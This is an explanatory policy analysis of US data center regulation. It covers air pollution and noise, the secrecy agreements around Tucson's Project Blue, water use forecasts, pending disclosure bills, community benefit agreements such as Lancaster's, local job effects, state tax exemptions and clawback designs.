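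How strict a permit is depends largely on how much pollution the site could emit. In areas that meet federal air standards, a group of turbines that could emit at least 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year generally needs the best available pollution controls. Sites that could emit less face lighter rules, which gives developers a reason to divide a project or promise to run the turbines less. State requirements may apply more broadly than federal approvals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*.

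Diesel backup generators are a smaller problem in normal times because they are mostly idle. Federal rules limit emergency generators to 100 hours of testing and maintenance a year but don't limit their use in emergencies. JLARC found that data centers produced less than 4% of northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions.

Even so, the generators may do damage, because there are thousands of them close to where people live. *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), by Yuelin Han and colleagues, estimates that Virginia's generators could cause $220 million to $300 million a year in health costs across several states, including those from deaths and asthma attacks. The estimate comes from a model that assumes the generators emit 10% of what their permits allow.

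The new federal law could make on-site turbines more common, because a developer who has to pay for every grid upgrade has more reason to avoid the grid. The law also shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds and limits who can sue. Critics warn that it will speed up data centers with their own, often highly polluting, power supply, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objects that the law exempts federal loans and some pipeline expansions from environmental review.

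Supporters answer that the law will also connect more clean power. King and colleagues estimated that it would reduce US greenhouse gas emissions by 5 million to 148 million tons in 2040, depending mainly on the cost of clean energy. Both sides can be right, since national emissions can fall while the air gets worse near a particular data center. Khanna's sixth right is mainly about this local pollution, which Congress has done much less to address than electricity bills. A draft bill from Sen. Markey's office would fund air monitoring and noise reduction.

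A state that wants to limit both electricity bills and air pollution could use its power under the new law to require data centers to obtain new generation, and also require that it be clean. Data centers would still pay for their own power lines, and they could use batteries when the grid was short of power. But obtaining clean generation takes longer than renting turbines, so a developer in a hurry may prefer a state that doesn't require it.

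### Noise

Data center noise comes mainly from cooling fans, and on-site turbines add to it. No general federal rule limits the noise neighbors hear from a data center. Congress stopped funding the Environmental Protection Agency's noise office in the early 1980s and left noise regulation largely to state and local governments.

Most local limits use a decibel scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, because human ears are less sensitive to it. This helps explain why Virginia residents complained about data centers that mostly met their local noise limits. A low, 100-hertz hum with an actual level of 70 decibels counts as about 51 on that scale, so it would meet a limit of 55. Low-pitched sound also travels through walls more easily than high-pitched sound.

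Little research has examined how living beside a data center affects health. Studies have linked long-term traffic noise to poor sleep and heart disease, and the World Health Organization recommends keeping average road noise at night below 45 decibels. Some of the Virginia data centers JLARC measured were louder than that, but a steady hum may affect people differently from passing cars.

A "strict" limit would therefore need a lower level at night and a separate low-frequency measurement like the one proposed in Indiana. It should also apply to the whole campus, because a town that approves and tests buildings one at a time could end up with a campus that breaks its noise limit. If each of four identical buildings produces 52 decibels at the nearest house, each meets a limit of 55, but together they produce about 58.

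## Disclosure before approval, including water use

Khanna's seventh right would give residents an independent impact report before officials vote on a data center, while there is still time to object to its noise, power demand or water use. His ninth would make the operator tell the local water provider how much water it expects to use.

In a "whereas" clause, Khanna complains that some developers use nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to hide a project's owner, water use, electricity demand and tax breaks. But none of his ten rights would ban such agreements or require a developer to name the owner. The tenth comes closest, as it calls for "full transparency" for tax exemptions and subsidies. An impact report could state a data center's power demand without naming the company that will run it.

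Nondisclosure agreements are common in the data center industry. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such an agreement, according to research cited in AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*.

### Project Blue in Tucson

In 2023, Pima County, Arizona, signed a nondisclosure agreement with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, about a proposed data center near Tucson called Project Blue. The county promised to keep the company's name secret for five years or until the project was finished, whichever came first. If anyone filed a public records request, the county had to give Amazon 10 days' notice so the company could ask a court to block the release, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025).

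The county's procurement director signed the agreement, and some elected officials did not know about it. Supervisor Matt Heinz told AZ Luminaria (2025) that he was bound by an agreement he hadn't known existed. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, met the project's leaders in 2023 but said she did not know they were planning a data center.

Residents learned almost nothing about the project until late spring of 2025. On June 17, the county supervisors rezoned the 290-acre site and agreed to sell it to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. Tucson council member Nikki Lee had access to the draft development agreement in May but could not discuss it publicly until July.

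In July, AZ Luminaria identified AWS as the company behind the project, using a county memo that officials said the county administrator had released by mistake. The same month, the City of Tucson published estimates of the project's water use, tax revenue and jobs in *Project Blue*, and held its first public meeting on July 23. On August 6, the city council unanimously rejected annexation, which would have given the site access to city water. The secrecy helped lead to that vote, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

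Residents therefore learned this before the city's decision but after the county's. Because the county had already approved the rezoning and the sale, Beale could go ahead without the city. It switched to air cooling, and AWS then withdrew, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). KGUN 9's *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction* reports that crews were clearing the land by April 2026, around the time a judge rejected opponents' claim that the county had hidden the purpose of the rezoning. Beale aims to finish in 2028, according to Kunichoff's *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026).

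Pima County changed its rules in September 2025 and must now name the company behind a project before any vote. Heinz said the public must get all the details 90 days ahead. But a year later, *What is Project Gravel?* (Ferguson, 2026) reported that county staff had spent months quietly evaluating another large data center under a code name, which Ferguson's newsletter learned through a records request. The new rule apparently allows this because its deadline depends on when the county votes.

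### The case for confidentiality

The best argument for secrecy is that it can keep land prices from rising. A developer often has to buy several neighboring parcels, and owners may raise their prices once they know the buyer is a rich technology company. A Minnesota Chamber of Commerce official made this argument against a state bill to ban the agreements, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers*.

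Developers also want to hide their plans from competitors, and some of their designs may contain trade secrets, according to Saxena's *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (2026). Some say they need secrecy to avoid breaking insider trading rules, Tom's Hardware reported in *Many talks between data center developers and local governments*. In Tucson, the head of the local chamber of commerce said the company did not want its employees to worry about relocation. He also told This Is Tucson that the company had warned, "if our name gets out there, we're done. We walk".

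These are reasons to hide a company's name while it compares sites, but they do not justify hiding a data center's water and power needs or keeping the name secret until the day of a vote. The argument about land prices was also weak in Tucson, because Beale was buying a single parcel from the county. If the buyer's identity had raised the price, taxpayers would have received the extra money.

TJ Ciccone, an Oracle executive, said at a conference covered by Bisnow that the public approval process reveals all the relevant facts, "NDA or not". This disclosure is useful only if the process starts early enough and every deciding body goes through it.

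Saxena reported that Representative Greg Landsman, who wants to ban the nondisclosure agreements, asked why data centers should be treated differently from factories or housing, since "all of that is public". He is partly mistaken, because economic development agencies have long signed such agreements for other kinds of projects. His comparison is an argument for limiting them in every industry.

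Microsoft promised in March 2026 to stop using nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and Amazon and OpenAI made similar promises in October and November. This suggests that a developer can manage without them, but the promises have gaps. Amazon's does not cover agreements it has already signed, and the company did not answer a question about contractors that negotiate for it, according to Infobae's *Amazon dejará de usar acuerdos de confidencialidad con gobiernos locales* (2026). An official in Wharton County, Texas, had signed an agreement with such a contractor. OpenAI's promise applies only to future campuses that it owns and operates, with exceptions for security and trade secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Pledges To Pay Its Own Power Bills, Drop NDAs* (2026).

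A ban on nondisclosure agreements also would not stop developers from using shell companies. IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company, signed a second agreement with Pima County in 2024. Bobcat Tucson Water LLC later applied to drill wells at the Project Blue site, so a resident who searched the state's records for "Beale" or "Amazon" might not have found the application.

### What an impact report could forecast

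Khanna's seventh right lists the subjects a report must cover. The list omits water because water has its own right, but neither right mentions greenhouse gas emissions. The table gives a rough judgment of how well an analyst could forecast each subject for one data center.

| Subject | Basis for a forecast | Likely accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | Capacity the developer requests from the utility | Good as a maximum, but actual use may be lower for years |
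| Utility bills | The utility's costs and the data center's contract | Fair for local equipment, poor for regional power prices |
| Noise | Equipment specifications and a sound model | Good once the developer has chosen the equipment |
| Air pollution | Emission rates and hours of operation | Good for turbines, weaker for emergency generators |
| Public health | Models of who breathes the exhaust | Rough |
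| Consumer prices | Local businesses' electricity costs | Very poor |
| Rents and housing | Incoming workers compared with vacant homes | Fair in a small town, poor in a large city |
| Jobs | Building schedule and staffing plan | Good for construction, fair for permanent jobs |
| Ten-year economic impact | A model of spending, taxes and jobs | Poor |

The effect on consumer prices is the hardest item on the list to estimate. Suppose electricity makes up 2% of a grocery store's costs, and a data center raises the store's electricity rate by 5%. The store's total costs would rise by 0.1%, or half a cent on a $5 loaf of bread. Nobody could separate that effect from the effects of changes in wages, fuel prices and wheat prices.

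An influx of construction workers affects rents more in a small place than in a large one. Project Blue's first phase was expected to bring 3,000 construction jobs to a metropolitan area of about a million people, where rents might not change noticeably. The same number of workers could fill every vacant apartment in a rural county of 10,000.

A ten-year forecast can become outdated quickly, as Tucson's own study did. It predicted $250 million in tax revenue from the first phase over ten years, including $97 million for the city. Within weeks the city had refused to annex the site, and within months the expected operator had withdrawn. Computers and other equipment made up $2.4 billion of the planned $3.6 billion investment. Operators replace much of this equipment well within ten years, so the forecast also depends on the cost of its replacements.

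A report could give ranges and state which effects are too small or uncertain to measure. If Congress instead required a figure for every item, residents might trust a guess about bread prices as much as a sound engineering estimate of power demand.

### Who writes the report, and what if it is wrong?

Khanna says the report must be "independent" but not who would choose its author or pay for it. The City of Tucson also called the consultant behind its economic study independent. The Chamber of Southern Arizona had hired that consultant in collaboration with the city and the county, and had signed a nondisclosure agreement with the company behind the proposed data center. The people who commissioned the study were trying to attract the data center, though that does not make the study's numbers wrong.

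It would be better if the developer paid a fee and the local government or a state agency chose the consultant. The consultant should also publish its assumptions and let residents comment on a draft. A county that badly wants the tax revenue may still pick a consultant who favors the developer, so it is probably safer for a state agency to choose.

The resolution also has no penalty for a forecast that proves wrong. Local officials can solve part of this problem by making forecasts conditions of approval. Tucson's draft agreement with Beale would have capped Project Blue's water use. It would have imposed higher prices and damages if the data center stayed above the cap, and let the city shut off the water if Beale did not comply.

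Without a cap, a developer has a reason to give a low estimate to win approval, but a cap gives it a reason to estimate high and leave itself room. The independent author would therefore have to check for errors in both directions. Officials also cannot turn a forecast about consumer prices into a condition, because nobody could prove that the data center had broken it.

### How this differs from existing environmental reviews

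The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects they carry out, fund or approve. A data center on private land often needs no major federal decision, so NEPA may not apply. AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes that Congress treat the construction of every data center as a major federal action. Each one would need an environmental impact statement, the most detailed kind of NEPA review.

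Some states, including California, New York and Washington, have their own environmental review laws, which cover many local approvals. But a by-right approval usually needs no review. California's law also does not treat a purely economic change as an environmental effect. The report Khanna proposes would cover more subjects than these reviews, including jobs and rents, and would apply to every AI data center.

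Like NEPA, the seventh right would require disclosure without dictating the decision. A council could still approve a data center after reading that it would be noisy and polluting.

The main objection to a broad report is delay. A full federal environmental impact statement often takes two years or more, and opponents can then sue over what it left out. A report that must also cover rents and consumer prices would give them more grounds to sue. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring a short report for small data centers and setting a deadline.

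### How a data center uses water

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat. Many data centers remove some of that heat by evaporating water. Evaporating one gallon removes roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat. A data center that ran at 100 megawatts for 24 hours and cooled itself only by evaporation would evaporate a little under a million gallons. Most use less, because they can rely on outside air in cool weather.

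An air-cooled data center can avoid nearly all of this direct water use. Liquid circulates in a closed loop past the computers and then through something like a car radiator, where fans blow the heat away. But the fans and chillers use more electricity than evaporative cooling does.

Data centers also use water indirectly, because many power plants evaporate water to cool the steam that drives their turbines. Berkeley Lab estimated in a 2024 report that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 211 billion gallons through their electricity. The indirect use may occur hundreds of miles away and is much lower if the power comes from solar or wind.

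Project Blue shows how much a data center's water use depends on its cooling method. Under the original plan, its two sites would have used about 1,910 acre-feet (622 million gallons) of water a year. After switching to air cooling, Beale estimated that the data center would use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*. Filling the cooling loop would take another one to three million gallons, which manufacturers recommend replacing every five to ten years.

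The water source also changed, from mostly treated wastewater in the original plan to groundwater from two wells on the site. The state permits allow Beale to pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year, more than four times its highest estimate. Residents would therefore need to know the source and the legal limit as well as the forecast, but Khanna asks only for "projected water consumption".

### The 32 and 33 billion gallons

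The resolution's 32 billion gallons and the 33 billion in the release from Rep. Ro Khanna's office are both the top of a range in the Berkeley Lab report. The lab projected that hyperscale data centers would directly consume 16 billion to 33 billion gallons of water a year by 2028. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) gives the full range. The upper figure in the Berkeley Lab report is 124 billion liters, or 32.76 billion gallons, which rounds to 33 billion. The resolution's figure probably comes from dropping the decimals.

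Khanna's "up to" is accurate, but he omits the lower end of the range, which is half as high. The projection excludes smaller data centers and all the water used at power plants.

Even 33 billion gallons a year is a small amount nationally, less than US public water systems withdraw in a single day. But moving water from wetter places is expensive, so a national total is a poor guide to the effect on a dry county. Project Blue's original demand would have been about 2% of the 33 billion gallons, but about 6% of the supply for Tucson's reclaimed water system.

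An annual total can also hide a shortage in summer, when data centers need the most cooling and lawns and farms need the most water. Water left over in January does not help a provider whose pipes and reservoirs can barely meet demand in July.

### What the water provider would decide

Under Khanna's ninth right, an operator would need a "written compatibility determination" from the local water provider before approval. The resolution does not define the phrase. It could mean that the provider has enough water in an average year, would have enough in a long drought, or could serve the data center without raising other customers' rates.

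A 2001 California law similarly requires public water systems to assess whether they can supply certain large projects for 20 years, including in dry years. But a city or county can still approve a project if the supply falls short, as long as it says so in its findings. Khanna's version appears stricter, because the provider could block the project. His proposal would need clear standards to prevent the provider from refusing or agreeing for political reasons.

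The ninth right does not say who would make the determination if a data center has no outside water provider. Project Blue shows how this could happen. Tucson's water department refused to serve the site, and in May 2026 it cut off a contractor who had been trucking in city water to control dust, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Tucson cuts off water for Project Blue, demands payback*. Beale could still drill its own wells. A bill could assign the determination in such cases to the state agency that issues well permits.

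The wording also leaves some of the information private. An operator would have to disclose its forecast to the water provider, but only the later, twice-yearly reports are expressly "for public review". If the provider had signed a nondisclosure agreement, residents might not see the forecast before the vote.

After a data center opens, reports on each site would be more useful than company averages. Amazon says its average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons of water a day, but Tom's Hardware's *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion* pointed out that the company does not separate ordinary cloud data centers from new AI ones. OpenAI has promised to publish water and electricity use for every site.

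Companies sometimes argue that water use is a trade secret. The city of The Dalles, Oregon, sued a newspaper in 2021 to keep Google's water use confidential, but settled in 2022 and released figures showing that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. AI Now Institute's *Prohibit Trade-Secret Exemptions From Public-Disclosure Laws* proposes that Congress state that such information can never be a trade secret. A monthly water total would reveal little about how a company designs its computers, so the rule is reasonable, at least for water.

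### Bills on secrecy and reporting

The No Secrets for Data Centers Act, which Landsman introduced with Republican Tom Barrett and Democrat Jamie Raskin, would stop government officials from using nondisclosure agreements to hide data center projects, a problem that Khanna's ten rights don't address. It would also deny companies government funding that comes with a condition of secrecy, according to WCPO's *New bill targets secrecy around data center projects*. Landsman expects the act to pass and plans to pursue it on its own and as part of his larger data center bill.

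If the act gives orders directly to state and local officials, it could face the same constitutional objection as a ban on state preemption. A safer wording would forbid developers from asking for or signing the agreements.

Most of the other bills concern data centers already running. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183) would require annual reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. An operator six months late could face a penalty, but the bill sets no amount, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. The Senate text lets the EPA withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so companies could try to keep their water use out of the published reports.

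Representative Rob Menendez's *Data Center Transparency Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 6984, would require the EPA to publish a report every three months on data centers' total water use and their effects on local water systems. The bill does not expressly require operators to give the EPA this data. It would also have the Energy Information Administration collect data on each center's energy use but publish only state totals.

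Representative Hillary Scholten of Michigan introduced H.R. 10005, the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on July 30. Under the bill, a Commerce Department agency would survey operators every year about their energy and water use, post the results on a public dashboard and list the companies that did not answer, according to *Congresswoman Scholten Introduces Two Data Center Accountability Bills* (Office of Rep. Hillary Scholten, 2026).

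Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois proposed S. 4213, which would collect monthly water totals and five-year projections. States would pass only anonymous, combined data to the federal government, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*.

| Measure | Data centers covered | What it would require | Before approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's seventh right | All AI data centers | Independent impact report | Yes |
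| Khanna's ninth right | All AI data centers | Water forecast and provider's finding, then reports twice a year | Yes, except the later reports |
| No Secrets for Data Centers Act | No minimum size reported | No secrecy agreements with officials | Yes |
| H.R. 9183 | AI data centers above 50 megawatts | Annual environmental reports | No |
| H.R. 6984 | All data centers | Water reports every three months, energy reports every six | No |
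| H.R. 10005 | No minimum size reported | Annual survey and public dashboard | No |
| S. 4213 | 25 megawatts or more | Annual reports with monthly totals | No |

Reports on operating data centers could improve later forecasts by letting analysts compare what earlier developers promised with what those developers used. But the reports come too late for the town that hosts the first data center. The federal bill closest to Khanna's seventh right, Representative LaMonica McIver's *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require developers to disclose information before they build.

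Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills against the secrecy agreements, but by late August 2026 only Delaware's legislature had passed one (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Around the start of October, a Pennsylvania senate committee approved a bill to ban the agreements (*Pa. Senate committee advances bill to prohibit NDAs in data center development*, 2026).

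California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have required data centers to give their water supplier an estimate of their water use before they could get a business license. On September 21, 2026, he signed seven other data center bills, three of which shift grid costs from households to operators, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A Florida House bill, *An act relating to the approval of data center facilities*, came closer to what Khanna wants. As filed, it would have prohibited approval until the developer's disclosures had been online for a set period. It would also have required written notice to certain nearby owners and renters, who might not think to check a government website.

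## Community benefit agreements, jobs, taxes and subsidies

Khanna's eighth and tenth rights concern the terms on which a community might want or accept a data center after reading an impact report. The eighth would require community benefit agreements. Khanna wanted these agreements to support things such as affordable housing, public computing resources and local venture capital. The tenth covers taxes and subsidies.

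### What makes an agreement enforceable

The local government or community group that signs a community benefit agreement usually agrees to support the project, or at least not oppose it, in return for the developer's promises, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. Who signs matters because people outside a contract usually can't enforce it in court.

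The company that signs a community benefit agreement may own little besides the data center, so World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* recommends that the signer's parent company sign too, and that the promises bind anyone who later buys the data center.

The promises also need numbers and deadlines. A judge can tell whether a company hired 40 local residents by December 2028, but not whether it "strove" hard enough to hire locally. The penalty must also exceed what the company saves by breaking the promise. Times Leader reported that Pennsylvania's December agreements with Amazon and QTS, which are with the state rather than a town, set a penalty of $25,000 a day. That is about $9 million a year, which a company building a multibillion-dollar campus could afford.

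Many benefits come as gifts rather than through agreements. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies gave the city of Saline, Michigan, $10 million for its recreation center after it was clear that the data center in neighboring Saline Township would go ahead. *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) quotes a legal expert who warns that towns cannot always enforce such informal offers.

### The Lancaster agreement

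In late 2025, Lancaster, Pennsylvania, made one of the first formal benefit agreements for a data center. It covers three buildings on two campuses for 20 years. The table gives the main terms in the City of Lancaster's *Community Benefits Agreement* (2025), the text that went to the city council.

| Subject | Promise | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million for two local funds | Depends on two of the three buildings |
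| Water | At most 20,000 gallons of city water a day per campus | Does not limit water from other sources |
| Noise | No louder than the existing background at nearby homes | After complaints, the city can demand a test only once every two years |
| Electricity | Entirely from clean sources | Certificates from anywhere in the country count |
| Jobs | A local hiring plan with percentage goals | Requires only "good faith efforts" |
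| Sale | The buyer must take on the seller's obligations | The city has no say over who buys |

The water limit is strict. The City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* says the previous user consumed 100,000 to 125,000 gallons a day.

The full $20 million is due only if the developers finance and open both buildings on the east campus. They owe $5 million when construction financing for each building begins and another $5 million when it starts operating, so they would owe only $10 million if they never built the second one. The third building, which is the largest, adds nothing to the total. Columbia Law School puts the total at $20.25 million because it adds a $250,000 planning payment, but the contract counts that payment toward the $20 million.

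If an owner on the east campus has ten-year contracts for only 60% clean power, it can also settle its clean energy obligation for the whole 20 years with a single payment of $5 million.

The city can collect missed contributions from a $20 million bank guarantee or, if it agrees to the substitution, from a guarantor company worth at least $100 million. For other violations, the owner has 30 days to fix the problem, and sometimes another 30. After that, the city can ask a court to order compliance or halt operations. Residents cannot enforce the agreement themselves.

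Lancaster had limited leverage to ask for more because its zoning officer had advised the developers in February 2025 that the zoning code already allowed data centers on both sites. In the agreement, the city also promised not to apply its planned data center rules to the project, with a two-year deadline for the developers to submit plans for the west campus.

### Can a benefit be both required and negotiated?

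Congress could require the developer and the community to sign an agreement before a data center goes ahead, and let them negotiate the terms. The community could then block the project by refusing to sign. If Congress instead set the terms, such as a payment per megawatt, the payment would in effect be a tax. Memphis took this simpler approach in 2025 when it reserved 25% of AI data center property taxes for public projects within five miles. A law could also set minimum terms and leave the rest to negotiation.

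The Constitution limits what a local government can demand from a developer. The Supreme Court has held that conditions on a building permit must be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A town could probably require a developer to repair roads that its trucks will damage. Requiring a contribution to local venture capital, which is on Khanna's list, would be much harder to justify.

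Anti-bribery laws also make it risky for officials to accept benefits explicitly in exchange for approval, Hoplamazian reported. Some states restrict the agreements too. Texas does not let local governments require them, according to World Resources Institute, so a federal law would have to override that rule or leave Texans with whatever developers offer. Bresnahan's bill avoids the problem by making an agreement a condition of federal tax incentives.

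A town that can refuse a data center should get better terms. Suppose a site is worth $200 million more to a developer than the next best one, and the data center would do $50 million of harm to the town. If the town can reject the project, it can hold out for anything between those amounts. Otherwise, the developer only has to offer enough to avoid delay and bad publicity.

Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, fits this pattern. It rejected a 15-building campus planned by NorthPoint Development in the fall of 2025, and NorthPoint sued. In May 2026, with the case pending, the company offered a $30 million fund, according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Hazle Township data center developer announces community development package*. It later raised the offer to $165 million, including $105 million for the township over 15 years and $10,000 for every eligible household once the first building could open,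 according to The Sunday Dispatch's *Project Hazlenut developer anounces $165 million community benefits package proposal*.

A county court upheld the refusal, and NorthPoint has appealed, according to IBTimes UK's *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens*. Many residents still don't want the data center. One who lives nearby said the payment would not match the loss in his home's value, according to PhillyVoice's *A data center developer is offering $10,000 payments* (2026).

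The borough of Olyphant, also in northeastern Pennsylvania, was less confident that it could refuse a data center. ERCOR Triboro, the developer of a seven-building campus, sued in June 2026, arguing that the zoning code already allowed data centers on its land. In November the council voted 5 to 2 to settle the suit and accept a $101 million benefit agreement, despite residents' objections. The borough's lawyer said that losing in court could leave the borough with no restrictions on the project, according to WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026).

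Olyphant's deal is worth about $14 million per building, compared with $11 million in the offer to Hazle, which has the advantage of still being able to refuse. The buildings may differ in size, but the comparison suggests that a town with a weak legal position does not always get less money.

### How many jobs a data center brings

Developers' forecasts roughly support the resolution's figure of fewer than 150 permanent workers at even the largest data centers, though some forecasts are higher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, which compares ten agreements between developers and local governments, lists about 50 permanent jobs in Marysville, Ohio, 70 in Warrenton, Missouri, and 200 in St. Louis. The Lancaster developers expect about 150 at each campus.

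Construction takes far more people, but only for a few years. In the summer of 2026, about 2,600 workers were building a data center in Ellendale, North Dakota, a town of 1,100.

The best available evidence on local employment comes from research by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. They compared places that got a data center with places where a developer had announced one and then canceled it. Counties that attract data centers were often growing quickly beforehand, so comparing them with other counties would have attributed jobs to data centers that would have appeared anyway. The data covered about 1,500 data centers and 52 canceled projects, with employment figures from 2003 to 2024.

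In areas that got their first large data center, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications over the following decade. Because these industries are small, the increases amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, while home prices rose by 2% to 5%, which helps owners but not people hoping to buy.

The results also depend on the type of data center. Hyperscale data centers and colocation facilities, where companies rent space, both increased data processing employment. Only hyperscale centers also increased telecommunications employment, probably because they need more fiber-optic connections and people to run them.

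Comparing data centers that opened with projects that were canceled is much better than a before-and-after count, but the study includes only 52 canceled projects. If developers canceled some of them because the local economy was weakening, the study would overstate the effect of the data centers that opened. The data also end before many of the largest AI campuses began operating. Brookings revised its earlier findings after expanding the sample, and it discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.

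Companies often claim a much larger effect. CoreWeave, the Lancaster project's first tenant, says each data center job generates more than six additional American jobs. Such figures usually come from models that trace spending through the economy, and many of the jobs they count may be far away, for example at a factory that makes cooling equipment. Hicks points out in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that most earlier research used such models and did not test whether data centers increased local employment.

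### Taxes and exemptions

A data center's owner usually pays property tax on the land and buildings. Many states also let local governments tax the computers inside, which are often worth more than the buildings. Most states exempt those computers from the sales tax that would normally apply when they are bought.

Loudoun County, Virginia, taxes data center computers at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, about five times its rate for houses. In fiscal 2027, it expects data centers to provide 45% of its local tax revenue and the amount they pay to rise by 14%, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The average homeowner's tax bill will still rise by about $141 because of higher property values, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*.

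Few places can expect the same result. Loudoun has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, and some places, for example Pennsylvania, do not let local governments tax business equipment. The gain can still be large for a very small town. Ellendale's mayor expects its tax base to grow from $3.5 million to $37 million within three years, but some rents there have doubled, pushing families out.

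The Regulatory Review reported that 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers. Texas waives its sales tax on equipment and on the electricity that runs it. To qualify, a data center generally needs at least 100,000 square feet, $200 million of investment and 20 new jobs within five years. If the whole $200 million went toward taxable equipment, the state would give up $12.5 million, or $625,000 for each required job.

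These exemptions have cost far more than states expected. The table draws on Bloomberg Government's *Data centers won billions in tax breaks. Some states are balking* and, for Ohio, on WPSU's *What to know about Pennsylvania’s data center tax exemption* (2026).

| State | Earlier figure | Later annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | About $100 million, projected | $1.6 billion |
| Ohio | $136 million, estimated | $1.6 billion |
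| Texas | $130 million, estimated | More than $1 billion |
| Georgia | $10 million in 2020 | $625 million |
| Illinois | $10 million at the start | $370 million |

Other reports put Georgia's cost at $1 billion or more. Fourteen states do not disclose their losses at all, according to a study by the watchdog group Good Jobs First, described in News From The States' *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

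The table counts all the tax that states waived, including tax they would never have collected because the data center would have gone elsewhere without the waiver. If a state waives $10 million for each of ten data centers, and three of them would otherwise have gone elsewhere, the state waives $100 million but loses only $70 million.

Bahar and Wright found that incentives equal only about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, compared with 62% in counties with colocation facilities. Power, land and fiber therefore probably matter more than incentives to hyperscale developers. States may have the most influence over colocation facilities, which do the least for employment.

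The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound policies, not subsidies* objects to calling the exemptions subsidies, because states usually exempt other businesses' equipment too. The usual reason for exempting equipment is that a business passes the tax on to its customers, who may then pay sales tax again on the final product. That argument is weaker in states that do not tax cloud services, where the equipment may be the only thing to tax.

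In 2026, 28 of the 38 states with data center tax incentives considered reducing or ending them, according to Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). The governors of Nebraska, Ohio and Illinois halted their states' incentives for new projects, according to Thomson Reuters' *MultiState Monitor*.

### Khanna's objection to Pennsylvania's tax breaks

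Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centers from its 6% sales tax on computer equipment. To qualify in a county with fewer than 250,000 people, a company must invest $75 million and create 25 jobs. In larger counties it must invest $100 million and create 45 jobs. It must also pay its workers at least $1 million a year in total, which a company with 45 employees could do by paying each about $22,000. Khanna's demand for "strong labor standards" would presumably rule out wages that low.

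Pennsylvania estimated in February 2026 that it would lose nearly $1.9 billion to the exemption over seven years, but told WPSU that it has no direct way to track the losses. The state house passed a bill to repeal the exemption, but the bill stalled in a senate committee. Governor Shapiro's August order limited the exemption to data centers that meet his standards.

Khanna told The Philadelphia Inquirer that large technology companies "shouldn't be getting these tax breaks to build". His resolution is milder, since its tenth right would allow a tax break with labor standards, transparency and a clawback. He was wrong to say that developers offer neighbors nothing, since NorthPoint had already made its $10,000 offer in Hazle Township.

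### How a clawback works

Suppose a county waives $10 million a year in property tax for ten years, and in return a company promises 100 permanent jobs by the end of year five. At the deadline, the county has waived $50 million and the company has 60 workers, a number that never rises. The table compares four possible contracts.

| Contract term | Company repays | Tax break in years 6–10 | Total subsidy | Subsidy per job |
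|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clawback | $0 | $50 million | $100 million | $1.67 million |
| Smaller tax break from year six | $0 | $30 million | $80 million | $1.33 million |
| Repayment in proportion to missing jobs, and a smaller tax break | $20 million | $30 million | $60 million | $1 million |
| Full repayment and cancellation | $50 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a proportional clawback, the county still pays the $1 million per job it agreed to. Full repayment is a stronger deterrent, but a company that expected to miss the target by two jobs might stop trying.

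Real agreements vary just as much. El Paso, Texas, can reduce its tax rebates if a data center has fewer than 50 employees. In Marysville, the job figures are only estimates, but the developer may have to repay up to three years of taxes if the data center shuts down for more than a year. Starting in 2029, St. Louis will compare actual tax revenue with the forecast and charge the developer $15,000 for every $100,000 shortfall. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that none of the ten agreements had binding job requirements, but its descriptions of El Paso, Warrenton and St. Louis include penalties for missing job targets.

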